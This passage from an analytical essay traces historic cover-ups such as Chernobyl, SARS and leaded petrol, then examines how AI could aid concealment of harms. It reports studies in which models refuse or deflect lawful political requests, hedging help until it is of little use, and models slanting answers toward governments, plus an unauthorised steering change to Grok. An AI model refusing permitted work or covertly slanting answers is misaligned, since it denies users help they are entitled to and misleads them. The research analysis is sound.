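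Peng Dehuai, the defence minister, criticised the exaggeration in a letter to Mao in July 1959. Mao dismissed him and began a campaign against people with similar opinions, and few officials then dared report a shortage. In Xinyang, a prefecture in Henan province where about a million people died, officials stopped the hungry from leaving and the post office held back some 12,000 letters, according to *Tombstone*, a history by the journalist Yang Jisheng based on provincial archives. False reports also misled the authorities. As the famine neared its peak, they believed they had 100 million tonnes more grain than they did, the economist Amartya Sen notes in *Development as Freedom* (1999).

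Reports of mass death in Xinyang reached the national leadership in the autumn of 1960. In November, about sixteen months after Peng's letter, it issued an emergency directive that gave villagers back their private plots, and in 1961 China began importing large amounts of grain. Outsiders could not estimate the deaths with any confidence until China published census data in the 1980s. Meng, Qian and Yared, in *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine* (2015), give a range of 16.5 to 45 million deaths.

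Meng, Qian and Yared also found that rural people retained enough food on average to avoid a severe famine, and that death rates were higher in regions that produced more grain per head. They attribute this to a procurement system that set quotas by expected output, took a larger share from productive regions, and could not adjust when a harvest failed. Such a system could starve people even if every report was accurate. The leadership had also heard of serious shortages in the spring of 1959, before Peng wrote. Concealment therefore explains only part of the famine, though it helps explain why the state kept collecting grain from starving villages.

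### Chernobyl

In 1983, tests at a Lithuanian reactor of the same type as Chernobyl's showed that inserting the control rods, which are supposed to shut a reactor down, could briefly raise its power. The designers told other plants about the effect and promised changes, but had not made them when a reactor at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986. The operators on duty do not seem to have understood the danger.

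The authorities evacuated the neighbouring town of Pripyat after about 36 hours and told the rest of the country nothing. On the morning of 28 April, a worker's contaminated shoes set off a radiation monitor at the Forsmark power station in Sweden, more than a thousand kilometres away. Swedish officials worked out that the material had come from the east and asked Moscow about it. That evening Soviet television broadcast a statement of a few sentences. Kyiv still held its May Day parade, and Mikhail Gorbachev did not address the nation until 14 May.

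The late warnings mattered most for children who drank milk containing radioactive iodine. Half of this iodine decays every eight days, so if a warning comes two weeks late, about 70 per cent has already decayed, much of it inside people. The UN's scientific committee on radiation counted more than 6,000 thyroid cancers by 2005 among people exposed as children or adolescents, and attributed a large share of them to the milk. Few of these patients had died by then. The accident killed about 30 people within months, and in 2005 a group of UN agencies projected up to 4,000 eventual deaths among the most heavily exposed. Researchers who also count small doses across Europe estimate much higher totals.

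The misleading account of what caused the Chernobyl accident lasted longer than the delay in reporting it. In August 1986 a Soviet delegation gave foreign experts in Vienna a detailed account that put most of the blame on the operators, and the International Atomic Energy Agency's safety advisers accepted it. In 1987 a Soviet court sentenced the plant's director and two colleagues to ten years. The same advisers did not publish a revised report, which gave much more weight to the reactor's design, until 1992. The operators had broken rules, so the 1986 account misled by overemphasizing their role. Soviet engineers quietly modified the other reactors of this type while the public still blamed the operators, which shows that repairs can go ahead despite a misleading verdict if the people making them know the truth.

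### SARS

The first known patient with SARS, a severe lung infection caused by a coronavirus, fell ill in Guangdong, in southern China, in November 2002. On 27 January 2003 a team of experts sent the provincial health bureau a report on the new disease. Yanzhong Huang, a specialist in Chinese health policy, describes what followed in *The SARS Epidemic and Its Aftermath in China* (2004). The report was "top secret", and for nearly three days nobody authorized to open it was available. The bureau then sent hospitals a bulletin during the New Year holiday, when most staff were away. Officials told the public nothing, because the law treated infectious diseases as state secrets until the health ministry announced them. By 8 February, people in Guangzhou were forwarding text messages about a deadly flu.

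On 21 February 2003 a doctor who had treated SARS patients in Guangzhou checked into a hotel in Hong Kong. Other guests caught the virus from him and carried it to Vietnam, Singapore and Canada. In early April China's health minister was still saying that Beijing had only 12 cases. Jiang Yanyong, a retired military surgeon, wrote to two television stations that one army hospital alone had about 60. Neither broadcast his letter, but it reached Time magazine, which published his claim. On 20 April the government dismissed the minister and the mayor of Beijing, and raised the city's count from 37 to 339.

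Twelve weeks passed between the secret report and this admission. Isolation and quarantine then stopped the epidemic by July, after 8,096 known cases and 774 deaths. SARS patients infect others mainly once they are visibly ill, so they are relatively easy to isolate in time. A virus that spread before symptoms appeared could have passed the crossing point in the earlier illustration during the same twelve weeks.

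### What the cases share

| Case | First credible warning | Who hid or disputed it, and how | Step blocked | What broke the delay | How long it lasted | Cost of the harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tobacco | Studies of 1939 and 1950 | Cigarette companies funded doubt | Attribution, then consequences | Surgeon General's review, leaks, court-ordered disclosure | 10 years from the Frank Statement to an official finding, 52 to the federal ruling | Over 100 million deaths in the 20th century |
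| Leaded petrol | Worker deaths in 1924, experts in 1925 | Companies financed friendly scientists | Detection of harm to the public, attribution | Catalytic converters, health rules, blood surveys | About 50 years to US health rules, 97 to the end of sale for cars | About 68 million US children with toxic exposure |
| Chinese famine | Peng's letter, July 1959 | Local officials inflated harvests, leaders punished critics | Reporting | Mass deaths that officials could no longer hide from Beijing | 16 months to the emergency directive, over 20 years to usable public data | 16.5 to 45 million deaths |
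| Chernobyl | Reactor tests in 1983 | Designers put off changes, the state stayed silent and blamed operators | Reporting, attribution, repair of the design | Swedish monitors, later an international review | Under 3 days to an admission, 6 years to a fuller account of the cause | About 30 early deaths, up to 4,000 projected among the most exposed |
| SARS | Secret report, January 2003 | Officials classified reports and undercounted | Reporting | A surgeon's letter, foreign press and health agencies | 12 weeks | 774 deaths |

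The last column gives the total harm in each case, which is greater than the harm caused by the delay, because some people would have smoked, starved or caught the virus even if everyone had been honest.

The delays range from days to most of a century, and much of the difference comes from how quickly the harm appears. Monitors detect radiation within hours, and a virus fills hospital wards within weeks. Smoking may take thirty years to cause a cancer that also has other causes, so a company can dispute the link without concealing any cases, and secrecy matters less. Tobacco companies left the warnings in public view and paid for arguments against them. *The science of spin* calls this "manufactured doubt" and finds it in other industries too, including asbestos, opioids and American football, where the league obscured the link between the sport and brain disease.

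In every case, somebody in a position to act had the important facts early, so lack of knowledge was seldom the problem. The European Environment Agency reached a similar view from a much larger set of cases. Its report *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001) covers 14 hazards, including asbestos and the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. In the preface, the agency's director wrote that a lack of political will seemed to matter even more than a lack of trusted information. The 2013 report of the same name adds nine more health hazards, among them leaded petrol and mercury poisoning at Minamata in Japan, and says that in all of them there was more than enough evidence for much earlier action. It attributes the delays to obstruction by businesses, but also to institutions that favour the status quo and the short term.

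If that is right, preventing concealment would have shortened many of these delays less than one might hope, because a government that can ignore a known harm doesn't need to hide it. But political will depends partly on what voters believe, and the cigarette companies spent heavily to give voters a reason to wait.

### What ended the concealment

Swedish radiation monitors exposed the Chernobyl accident within two days because they were already running for another purpose and Moscow could not switch them off. The American blood surveys did something similar for lead, though much later. Lead might have been removed from petrol decades sooner if anyone outside the industry had been taking such measurements in the 1930s. Independent measurement also doesn't require anyone to take a personal risk to report a problem.

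Insiders can expose a concealment, but they need a forum that is independent of the actor and willing to listen. Jiang Yanyong succeeded because a foreign magazine would print what Chinese television would not. An anonymous source supplied the Brown and Williamson papers, and researchers could publish them in a country with a free press. Peng Dehuai was a marshal and had facts on his side, but he could appeal only to the man he was criticising. A British scientist who campaigned against leaded petrol from the late 1960s was free to publish, but according to The Independent, his colleagues marginalised him for years before events vindicated him. AI may also change how many insiders a concealment requires.

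Foreign observers were decisive for Chernobyl and SARS, where the harm crossed a border, but they did little for starving Chinese villagers. Edgar Snow, an American journalist with long experience of China, toured the country in 1960 on an official itinerary and denied that there was mass starvation.

Courts produced by far the most evidence, but they were the slowest to act, and the smokers of 1954 were old or dead by the time the companies had to hand over their files. The Minnesota depository eventually held 93 million pages, according to SEATCA's *One final look inside the archive that exposed Big Tobacco*. *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress* credits research on such documents, from 1995 onwards, with persuading governments to stop treating the industry as a partner. Only a court could have forced the companies to release these files, as one later forced the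 British Post Office to do over its faulty Horizon software.

When other warnings failed, visible damage was the last thing that could expose a problem. In Xinyang, the deaths became impossible to hide only after about a million people had died. Visible damage can also draw attention away from harm that is harder to see. After the poisonings at Bayway, the companies made their factories safer, so the public no longer saw workers being poisoned but still breathed leaded exhaust.

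### Whether information speeds relief

Sen famously claims that no substantial famine has ever struck an independent democracy with a reasonably free press. Famines are easy to prevent, he argues, because they usually threaten only a small part of the population, and a government can give those people work or food. Rulers do not starve, but elections and newspapers give them a reason to act, and newspapers also show them where people are hungry. India had its last great famine in 1943, under British rule, and none after independence, while China had the worst famine in history.

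Critics point to deaths from hunger in Bihar in 1966 and 1967, Malawi in 2002 and Niger in 2005, all under elected governments. Whether these refute Sen depends on what counts as a famine and as a democracy. Sen stresses a narrower limit, which is that newspapers report sudden starvation much better than ordinary malnutrition. He and Jean Drèze calculated that everyday excess deaths in India matched the toll of China's famine every eight years. The same limit fits the other cases. Tobacco and leaded petrol did their damage for decades in democracies with a free press, and newspapers carried the Frank Statement.

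Comparing whole countries also leaves the cause uncertain, because democracies differ from dictatorships in many ways. Besley and Burgess (2002), in *The Political Economy of Government Responsiveness*, partly avoided this problem by comparing 16 large Indian states from 1958 to 1992. They recorded shocks (falls in food production and flood damage to crops) and measured how much subsidised food each state distributed and how much it spent on disaster relief. They asked whether states with more newspaper readers responded more strongly to a shock of the same size.

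State governments responded more to falls in food production where newspaper circulation was higher. In a state with median circulation, a 10 per cent fall in food production was associated with a 1 per cent rise in food distribution. In a state at the 75th percentile, the rise was 2.28 per cent. On average, 1 per cent more circulation was associated with 2.4 per cent more food distribution and 5.5 per cent more relief spending. Newspapers in local languages accounted for the effect, and those in English and Hindi showed little of it. This is what one would expect if the local press tells voters how their own state government behaves. States with higher turnout and closer elections also responded more.

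States with many newspaper readers might simply have better governments, so Besley and Burgess controlled for fixed differences between states and for nationwide changes from year to year. They also used patterns of newspaper ownership to isolate differences in circulation that relief policy was unlikely to have caused. A causal reading is therefore plausible but not settled, because ownership could be related to politics in other ways. The study also concerns droughts and floods, which no state could have concealed, so it shows the effect of publicity after a harm is detected and offers little evidence about how newspapers uncover hidden harms. It is still useful evidence for premise 5, because it suggests that keeping a known harm out of public discussion can also delay relief.

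### Concealments that nobody has found

All five concealments are known only because they failed. They are not evidence that the truth usually comes out, because concealments that succeeded would be missing from the record.

A made-up example shows how strong this bias could be. Suppose there are 200 concealed harms, of which 100 each have a 20 per cent chance of being exposed in any year and the other 100 each have a 1 per cent chance. After thirty years, practically all of the first group have been exposed, but only about 26 of the second, leaving 74 still hidden. About 79 per cent of the 126 cases a historian can study are therefore from the easily exposed group, though the two groups were the same size.

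Even the known cases have gaps. *Tobacco industry issues management organizations* draws on some of the more than 47 million pages released through lawsuits, but warns that it probably understates what the industry did because the companies had a history of destroying documents. Facts about leaded petrol, another famous case, also emerged late. Joseph Leslie, who was injured in the poisonings at Bayway, spent forty years isolated in a psychiatric hospital and died there in 1964. Most of his family had thought he was long dead, and did not learn of the poisonings until 2005.

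Misdirection is probably harder to detect than silence, because it gives people an answer. In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and in 1988 they presented this explanation in the United States with enough medical detail to persuade some of the experts who heard it. Boris Yeltsin admitted the military's responsibility in 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed. If it had survived, tainted meat might still be the accepted explanation. In 1994 Matthew Meselson and colleagues showed in Science that the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory.

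The objection is sound. The cases show that determined actors often failed to keep a serious harm hidden, and how they failed, but they cannot show how often concealment succeeds. The bias should be smaller for very large harms, since demographers can find a famine in census data whatever officials wrote at the time. It is likely to be worst for slow harms that resemble ordinary illness, where premise 5 depends most on concealment lasting.

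### When the alarm is false

Some warnings are wrong, and acting on them can hurt people. In January 1976, twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a new strain of influenza that resembled the 1918 pandemic strain, and one of them died. President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country, at a cost of $135 million. About 40 million people had received the vaccine when the campaign ended. No epidemic followed, and the vaccinations led to some deaths.

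In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter of the European Environment Agency's 2013 report, Hansen and Tickner tried to find out how common false alarms are. They searched the literature, interviewed experts and collected 88 alleged cases of needless regulation. They counted a case as a false alarm only if regulators had acted on the suspected risk and later evidence gave at least "high confidence", meaning 67 per cent or more, that the risk was not real. Four cases met both conditions: the swine flu campaign, warning labels on the sweetener saccharin, American reluctance to allow food irradiation, and a decision to plant extra maize against a blight that did not return. In about a third of the 88 cases the risk was real, and in another third the evidence was still uncertain. The rest included alarms that had led to no regulation.

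The Scientific Alliance, a British group critical of environmental regulation, objected in an article on Cambridge Network that the definition had produced the result, because a scare that leads to no new rule cannot count, however much damage it does, and the confidence threshold rests on Hansen and Tickner's judgement. The Alliance's best example is the claim that the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine causes autism. It says Hansen and Tickner treated the claim as unresolved, but their text places it among the unregulated alarms and cites large studies that found no link. The Alliance is right, though, that the scare did harm without any regulation, because frightened parents did not have their children vaccinated.

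The figures also give the critics some support. Only four of the 88 cases, under 5 per cent, were confirmed false alarms, but the share would rise to more than a third if every uncertain case turned out to be one too. Neither figure is the chance that a given warning is false. Critics of regulation picked the 88 cases, which should inflate the share, while scares that regulators ignored can't be counted, which lowers it. The study shows that many of the favourite examples of overreaction were not overreactions, but not that regulators can safely act on every warning.

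The European Environment Agency has a better argument for acting early, which does not depend on the count. A government can cancel a precaution that proves needless, after society has lost some money and some years of a useful product, but ignoring a real warning may cause permanent damage. The argument holds when the precaution is reversible and the harm is not, as when a town drinks bottled water for a month while a laboratory tests its wells. It fails when the precaution can kill, as a vaccine occasionally does, or when it keeps people from something that would have saved them.

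The swine flu campaign could have allowed for this difference. One member of the government's vaccine committee suggested making the vaccine and storing it until the signs of a pandemic were clearer. The head of the federal disease agency and a few others discussed the idea during a break and rejected it, because distributing the vaccine after an outbreak had begun would take too long. They may have been right about that, but the full committee never properly discussed the option.

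## What limited earlier control of information, and what AI changes

Jiang Yanyong, an army doctor, could expose the undercounting of SARS because Beijing needed army doctors to treat the patients, and those doctors could see how many there were. Earlier systems for controlling what a population knows all depended on people who might talk, and most had other weaknesses too. How much AI adds to the danger depends on which of those weaknesses it removes.

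### Broadcasters and informers

A state broadcaster needs only a small staff of editors to decide what millions of people hear. But it sends everyone the same programme, including people who know from experience that it is false, and broadcasting doesn't show who believed it. It also competes with foreign stations. Most East Germans could receive West German television, and many watched it regularly. The area around Dresden, where reception was poor, became known as the "valley of the clueless".

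East Germany also had the Ministry for State Security, or Stasi, a secret police force and foreign intelligence service. By 1988 it had more than 91,000 full-time employees and 189,000 unofficial collaborators, according to the BStU, the German agency that looked after its files. In a country of 16 to 17 million people, that was about one employee for every 180 residents, or one person for every 60 including collaborators. Officers opened letters, tapped telephones and recruited people to report on their friends. From the 1970s they also practised what the ministry called *Zersetzung* ("decomposition"). They studied a dissident's life and secretly damaged it, for instance by spreading rumours of an affair or blocking a promotion. Many victims blamed colleagues or themselves. Each case took so much of an officer's time that the Stasi could treat thousands of people this way but not millions.

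The East German state also had to trust many people. Werner Stiller, a Stasi officer, fled to West Berlin in January 1979 with secret documents that exposed agents in the West. In October 1989, about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig, and the forces assembled to stop them stood aside. Some members of the workers' militia had already refused to turn out. That winter, citizens occupied the Stasi's offices and stopped officers from destroying the files, which is one reason the Stasi's staff numbers are known so exactly.

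### What Chinese censors delete

The Chinese government faced a harder task in the 2000s, when hundreds of millions of people became able to publish. It made internet companies responsible for most of the censoring and threatened to fine them or shut them down if they failed. *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression* (King, Pan and Roberts, 2013) reports that a single website might employ up to 1,000 censors, and that another 20,000 to 50,000 internet police and monitors worked for the state.

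To find out what the censors removed, the three political scientists wrote software that collected posts from 1,382 Chinese websites in the first half of 2011, then checked repeatedly which posts had disappeared. Because the censors read posts by hand, the software often collected posts before a censor had read them. The censors removed about 13 per cent of posts, mostly within a day, and often left a notice in place of the missing page.

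King and colleagues found evidence that the censors were trying to prevent people from acting together, rather than to suppress criticism as most scholars had assumed. They identified the event behind each of 87 bursts of online discussion and compared the share of posts deleted during the burst with the share deleted at other times. The share rose by 27 percentage points on average for events that could bring people onto the streets, and fell slightly for government policies and ordinary news. Posts that fiercely criticised the government were no more likely to be deleted than others, and during bursts about the first kind of event the censors deleted posts by the government's supporters as well as its critics. They even deleted a rumour that iodine in salt protects against radiation, which had sent people rushing to buy salt after the Fukushima accident.

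One of the most heavily censored bursts of posts concerned a harm much like the leaking tank. Posts from Suyang County described children made ill by lead from battery factories and alleged that hospitals would not release the test results. In January 2011, villagers gathered at the factory to demand answers. On this theory, the censors objected to the gathering rather than the complaint, but either way, a parent in the next village looking for information about the lead could not find the posts.

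### Distraction and inconvenience

The Chinese state also adds posts of its own. In December 2014 an anonymous blogger released two years of emails from the propaganda office of Zhanggong, a district of about 470,000 people. In *How the Chinese Government Fabricates Social Media Posts for Strategic Distraction*, King, Pan and Roberts (2017) extracted 43,757 fabricated posts from these emails. More than 99 per cent came from government bodies such as the tax bureau, the sports bureau and the district court. People wrote them all, apparently without bots. As far as the emails show, the writers received no extra pay, despite a popular rumour that the state paid people 50 Chinese cents for each comment that defended the government.

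In a random sample of 200 posts by these commentators, King and colleagues found none that argued with the government's critics, although journalists and scholars had thought that this was what the commentators did. About 80 per cent of the posts cheered for China, its martyrs or its future, and many came in bursts. On the evening of a riot in Shanshan, in far western China, the district reported to its superiors that it had created hundreds of posts on subjects such as local economic development.

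The researchers estimate that 448 million posts a year are fabricated nationwide, or about one in every 178 posts on commercial sites. They extrapolated from one district, assuming that officials elsewhere post at the same rate per internet user, so the figure could be far off. The evidence about content is better. In a sample of 100 other counties, accounts that fitted the Zhanggong pattern also posted mostly praise. Posing as ordinary users, the researchers asked the owners of such accounts whether they had experience of guiding public opinion. Fifty-nine per cent said yes, compared with 57 per cent of known commentators and 19 per cent of other users. But the researchers could not measure how well the posts distracted anyone.

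Roberts, one of the three, gives a general account of such methods in her 2018 book *Censored* and summarises it in an interview, The Monkey Cage's *China is weaponizing online distraction* (2018). She calls fabricated distraction "flooding" and control through inconvenience "friction". A government creates friction when it slows a website, removes posts or moves a page lower in search results. Determined people can still find the information, but most people are impatient, so a little extra effort puts them off. Fear is effective against journalists and activists, who are few, but a government cannot credibly threaten everyone with a phone.

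Both methods work best when people do not notice them. *How Sudden Censorship Can Increase Access to Information* (Hobbs and Roberts, 2018) shows that when a government suddenly blocks something people already use, many learn to evade censorship. After China blocked Instagram, people who had never bothered to get round the national firewall did so. Once outside, they went from pictures of pop stars to banned political sites, according to Stanford APARC's *China's Great Firewall Is Built on Friction-based Censorship, Says Margaret Roberts*. Roberts adds there that friction also fails in a crisis, when people want information enough to look for it. This suggests that friction hides slow harms better than fast ones. An epidemic makes people search for information, but a solvent that damages a few people's livers each year may never cause enough alarm to make them search.

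This history shows four main limits. Controlling information took many workers, who could leak or refuse. A state could give close attention to a few people or cursory attention to many, but it lacked the resources to give everyone close attention. Its power mostly ended at the border. Deletions left gaps that outsiders could see and count.

### Fewer people who could leak or refuse

Language models can read and write posts, so a state or company could run a large operation with far fewer people. This probably matters more for secrecy than for wages. If each of the 448 million posts took a minute to write, the whole effort would occupy about 3,700 full-time employees, whom China can easily afford. But the work passed through offices all over the country, and one office's emails were enough to reveal how it was done.

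A simple calculation shows how much the number of insiders matters. Call the chance per year that a concealed harm comes to light its exposure rate. Suppose that leaks are the only route to exposure, that each insider has a one in 1,000 chance of leaking in any year, and that they decide independently. With *n* insiders, the exposure rate is

1 − 0.999ⁿ

The chance of exposure within a year is 63 per cent with 1,000 insiders, 10 per cent with 100, and 2 per cent with 20. Over ten years, exposure is almost certain with 1,000 insiders and has an 18 per cent chance with 20.

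Real insiders influence one another, and members of a small circle are usually more loyal than clerks and have more to lose. That lowers the exposure rate further, but each member also knows more, so a single leak does more damage. An AI system may also keep written instructions and logs that one engineer could copy. Firms have often kept secrets in small circles without AI, as the tobacco companies did with their lawyers. AI would therefore make the largest difference to concealments that used to need thousands of people, and states carried out most of those.

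Replacing the people who carry out a cover-up with AI removes one source of exposure, but it does much less to stop people who encounter the harm itself from exposing it. Employing fewer censors doesn't reduce the number of doctors who see the patients, and the Swedish technicians who detected radiation from Chernobyl had no part in the Soviet cover-up.

Developers have trained many models to decline direct requests for help with things like rigging an election or silencing the press, so a model can sometimes refuse work that a frightened clerk would have done. But the developer decides what the model refuses and can change it in the next version, an option that officials in Leipzig didn't have when they wanted a more obedient militia.

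### Close attention to everyone

Chinese censors seem to have judged events rather than individual posts. King and colleagues suggest one practical reason: thousands of censors would never agree on which posts might start a protest. Keyword filters are quicker but clumsy. A filter for Zengcheng, where migrant workers rioted in 2011, would also catch posts about the town's lychee harvest. Users also evaded filters by writing "river crab", which in Chinese sounds like "harmonious", a word from the official slogan "harmonious society". A language model can often tell from the context what a post is about, so such tricks work less well. In principle, it could also give millions of people the individual attention that the Stasi reserved for a few thousand, though tailored messages may or may not change anyone's mind.

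The restrictions in current models are much less refined than that. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, tested ten models: four from American companies, four from Chinese companies, and two smaller ones that anyone can download. They wrote 216 political requests in the voice of an ordinary citizen who wants help with something lawful and peaceful. Each request came in several versions that differed in one respect at a time. The activity took place in China, a foreign democracy or invented towns. The user wanted either to organise other people, for instance in a petition drive or a strike, or to research and write something alone, and either supported or opposed the government's policy.

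The Chinese models refused 86 per cent of the requests set in China, but 24 per cent of the same requests when they were set abroad and 28.5 per cent when they were set in invented towns. The Chinese model Kimi provided a plan when asked for help with a lawful petition in Canadian cities, but declined and recommended official channels when the cities were Chinese.

The Chinese models also refused 60 per cent of requests to organise people, compared with 33 per cent of requests for solitary work. The gap remained when requests supported the government: the models refused 54 per cent of those to mobilise people and 24 per cent of those to write. For non-political activities such as a charity book drive, a request to organise raised refusals by only 8 percentage points, so organising alone can't explain the gap. The pattern closely resembles the one King and colleagues found in the deletions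 of 2011.

Liu and colleagues say their experiment cannot distinguish the effects of Chinese regulation from those of training data or a developer's general caution. American models also refused 23 per cent of the requests set in China and almost none of the others, and they too were warier of organising. A broader comparison tested whether Chinese models are especially likely to refuse political requests as opposed to other harmful ones, but the result could easily be due to chance.

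The Chinese models also refused 42 per cent of requests that criticised the government without organising anybody, which human censors had mostly allowed. They refused even though three of the four, when asked to classify such requests, recognised 95 per cent of them as not organising anybody. Liu and colleagues think the developers may be playing safe, since a company risks punishment for allowing too much but not for refusing too much. The models therefore block more criticism than human censors did, and rulers learn less about what their subjects are complaining about.

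### Restrictions and slant that cross borders

Censorship law binds companies that operate in the country, which is why Jiang's claim could appear in a foreign magazine. In the past, restrictions also didn't carry over to exported technology, so a printing press sold abroad would print anything.

Liu and colleagues argue that with AI, how far a restriction reaches depends on where it is. A filter on a company's own servers affects only people who use that company's service. A restriction in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds, is carried into every downloaded copy and every product built on one. A newspaper in Nairobi might then have a research assistant that avoids certain Chinese subjects, though no Chinese official has any authority over the newspaper.

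The experiment could not separate the two kinds of restriction, so Liu and colleagues present the point as conditional. Some of their evidence supports it, because the two downloadable models also refused requests about China more often than requests about other places (37 per cent compared with 22 per cent). But the gap is small, and both models are small and one is American.

Official text can also cross borders without anyone restricting anything. Developers train models on large collections of web pages, and governments publish much that is free to copy, while many independent newspapers charge for access. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, searched the Chinese part of an open training collection called CulturaX for news that the Chinese authorities had scripted or selected. They found close matches in 3.1 million documents,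 or 1.64 per cent of the total, about 41 times the number that came from the Chinese Wikipedia. Among pages that mentioned particular leaders and political institutions, the share ranged from 3 to 24 per cent. Only 12 per cent of the matching pages came from known government or news sites, so most of this text had spread to other parts of the web.

To test whether such text changes a model's answers, Waight and colleagues further trained three versions of Llama 2, an older downloadable model from the American company Meta whose original training included little Chinese. They trained one version on news scripted by the state, another on unscripted news from state-controlled media on the same topics and dates, and a third on ordinary Chinese web pages. After only 6,400 scripted articles, the first version's answers to questions in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than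 the original model's almost 80 per cent of the time. The other texts had weaker effects. The original model answered yes when asked whether China is an autocracy, but after training on 64,000 scripted articles it answered that China was a democratic country.

The researchers then looked for the same effect in commercial models. Nine research assistants compared answers that OpenAI's GPT-3.5 gave to questions about China in Chinese and in English, without knowing which prompt language had produced which answer. They judged the answer to the Chinese prompt more favourable to the government 75 per cent of the time. For questions on other subjects, they chose it no more often than chance would predict. A wider audit covered 37 countries that are each home to most of the world's speakers of a language, such as Vietnam, Hungary and Iceland. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic tended to portray a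 government more favourably in the country's own language than in English if the country had little press freedom. This tendency weakened or vanished where the press was free.

The audit shows a correlation, which might be explained by the many other ways that countries without a free press differ from the rest. The training experiment establishes a cause, but only in a small model trained on a high concentration of the scripted articles. In a commercial model's training data, those articles are scattered among billions of other pages. Waight and colleagues acknowledge that no single study settles the matter and that they don't know how well their experiment imitates commercial training. They reasonably rely on the studies together, and they think most of the influence so far has been unintended.

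None of this research tested questions about a concealed harm, and praising a leader is different from concealing one. But the same mechanism could preserve a false account of an accident. If language models had existed in 1985, their Russian training text would have attributed the anthrax deaths in Sverdlovsk to tainted meat. A doctor in another country who asked about the deaths in Russian might have received that explanation with no sign of where it came from.

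### Refusals that nobody can count

King and colleagues could count deletions because each deleted post had first existed in public. Liu and colleagues point out that only the user who asked sees a model's refusal, so a refusal leaves no missing post to count. If 50 residents of the town with the leaking tank each asked an assistant to help with a petition, and each got a polite suggestion to contact the firm, none of them would know that the others had received the same answer.

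Even the user may not realise that a model has avoided the question. In Chinese, the models refused outright less often than in English and deflected more, for instance by recommending official channels or hedging their help until it was of little use. Deflections made up 23 per cent of their political replies in Chinese and 2 per cent in English. Slant is even harder to notice, because the user does receive an answer.

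Researchers can still measure these things, as both studies show. In one respect this has become easier, because anyone with access to a model can ask it the same question a thousand times, without having to collect the material before a censor deletes it. But auditors find only what they think to ask about. A company can also give different users different answers, so the version an auditor tests may not be the one the residents use.

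In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa when users asked about baseball and other unrelated subjects. The term refers to a false claim that the country's white farmers are victims of an extermination campaign. The public noticed at once, and within about two days xAI said someone had made an unauthorised change to the software that shapes Grok's replies. Waight and colleagues cite the episode as an example of a developer's direct control over a model, in contrast to the slower influence of training data.

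The change was easy to notice because Grok posted its replies publicly on the social network X, and the replies had nothing to do with the questions. It would have been much harder to notice if the change had only softened private answers about one firm's solvent. People asking about the solvent would have expected an answer about it, and few would have known enough to find the answer odd. The episode shows that clumsy steering can fail within days, but not how often careful steering succeeds, just as exposed cover-ups reveal little about those that stay hidden. It also shows that such a change requires few people. A single alteration, which the company said it had not approved, affected conversations all over the world within hours.

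### Rival models

One objection is that AI is much less centralised than broadcasting was. An East German viewer had two state channels and whatever else the aerial could pick up. A person today can ask Claude, GPT, Gemini, Grok or DeepSeek, or download a model and run it at home, where no company can change it. Liu and colleagues also found the restrictions easy to get around. People can retrain downloaded models too. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity released a version of DeepSeek's R1 that would discuss the Tiananmen killings, which the original avoided.

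This is a good reply to anyone who fears a single AI broadcaster, at least in countries where people can choose their models. It is weaker in China, where the main American assistants are not officially available. It also assumes that users know when to look elsewhere. East Germans did, because they knew whose television they were watching and could easily switch to the West German news. Someone who gets a fluent, slightly slanted answer about the water supply has no particular reason to ask a second model. Roberts's point about impatience also applies here, since a restriction that any determined person can evade may still work on nearly everybody else.

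Rival models are also less independent than rival broadcasters. The American companies compete with each other and have no wish to please Beijing, but Waight and colleagues found the same tendency in both OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, presumably because they had learned from much the same web pages. Comparing two models is therefore a poor way to catch an error in their shared training text, although it is a good way to catch a developer's interference, as in Grok's case.

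### Differences of kind and of degree

Most of what AI changes is a matter of degree. Small groups have always kept secrets better than large ones, and AI lets fewer people run a larger operation. The Stasi already tailored its methods to individuals, and AI could make that affordable for whole populations. Unseen omissions are not new either, since search companies could push a page far down the results without telling anyone long before chatbots existed. But a large enough difference in degree can matter a great deal. In the calculation above, reducing the number of insiders from 1,000 to 20 lengthens the average wait for a leak from under two years to about fifty.

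A model that refuses to help people draft, translate or organise acts before there is anything to delete, which makes it different in kind from restrictions on publication. Censors could delete the villagers' posts about lead, but they had no say while the villagers were writing them. How much this matters depends on how far people come to rely on models for such work, since someone who can write a petition without help loses very little.

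If further evidence confirms that restrictions travel in a model's weights, they would also be a new kind of control. A censored textbook has the same omissions when it is used abroad, but it can omit only what its editors thought of. A model can apply what it learned in training to requests that nobody had made at the time, including ones about harms not yet discovered.

No state has built a system of control that leaves no human in a position to refuse. Such a system would be another difference in kind, and the most serious one. A language model cannot do the job of the police and militiamen who stood aside in the streets of Leipzig.

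## Whether AI can change what the public believes about a harm

AI could let a few people send a different message to every resident of a town, but they would gain little if residents ignored or disbelieved the messages. Most of the relevant experiments concern opinions on public policy rather than beliefs about who caused an injury. They are still the best available evidence of how much a language model can change people's minds, and under what conditions.

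### What one conversation does

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with one of 19 language models instructed to argue for a particular side, and then rated the statement again. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average and together covered 707 issues. The researchers measured the effect by comparing the final ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

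Talking to a model changed people's opinions more than reading its arguments did. A conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4o shifted opinion by 2.94 points more than a 200-word message from the same model, or 41 per cent more. With GPT-4.5 the advantage was 3.60 points, or 52 per cent. These figures imply that reading shifted opinion by about 7 points and talking by about 10. A month later, between 36 and 42 per cent of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained, so a 10-point shift would have shrunk to about 4.

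A firm that wanted people to stay in doubt about its tank for three years would therefore have to keep making its case. That would get harder as more residents fell ill, whereas someone who has changed their mind about a tax does not see comparable evidence build up against their new view.

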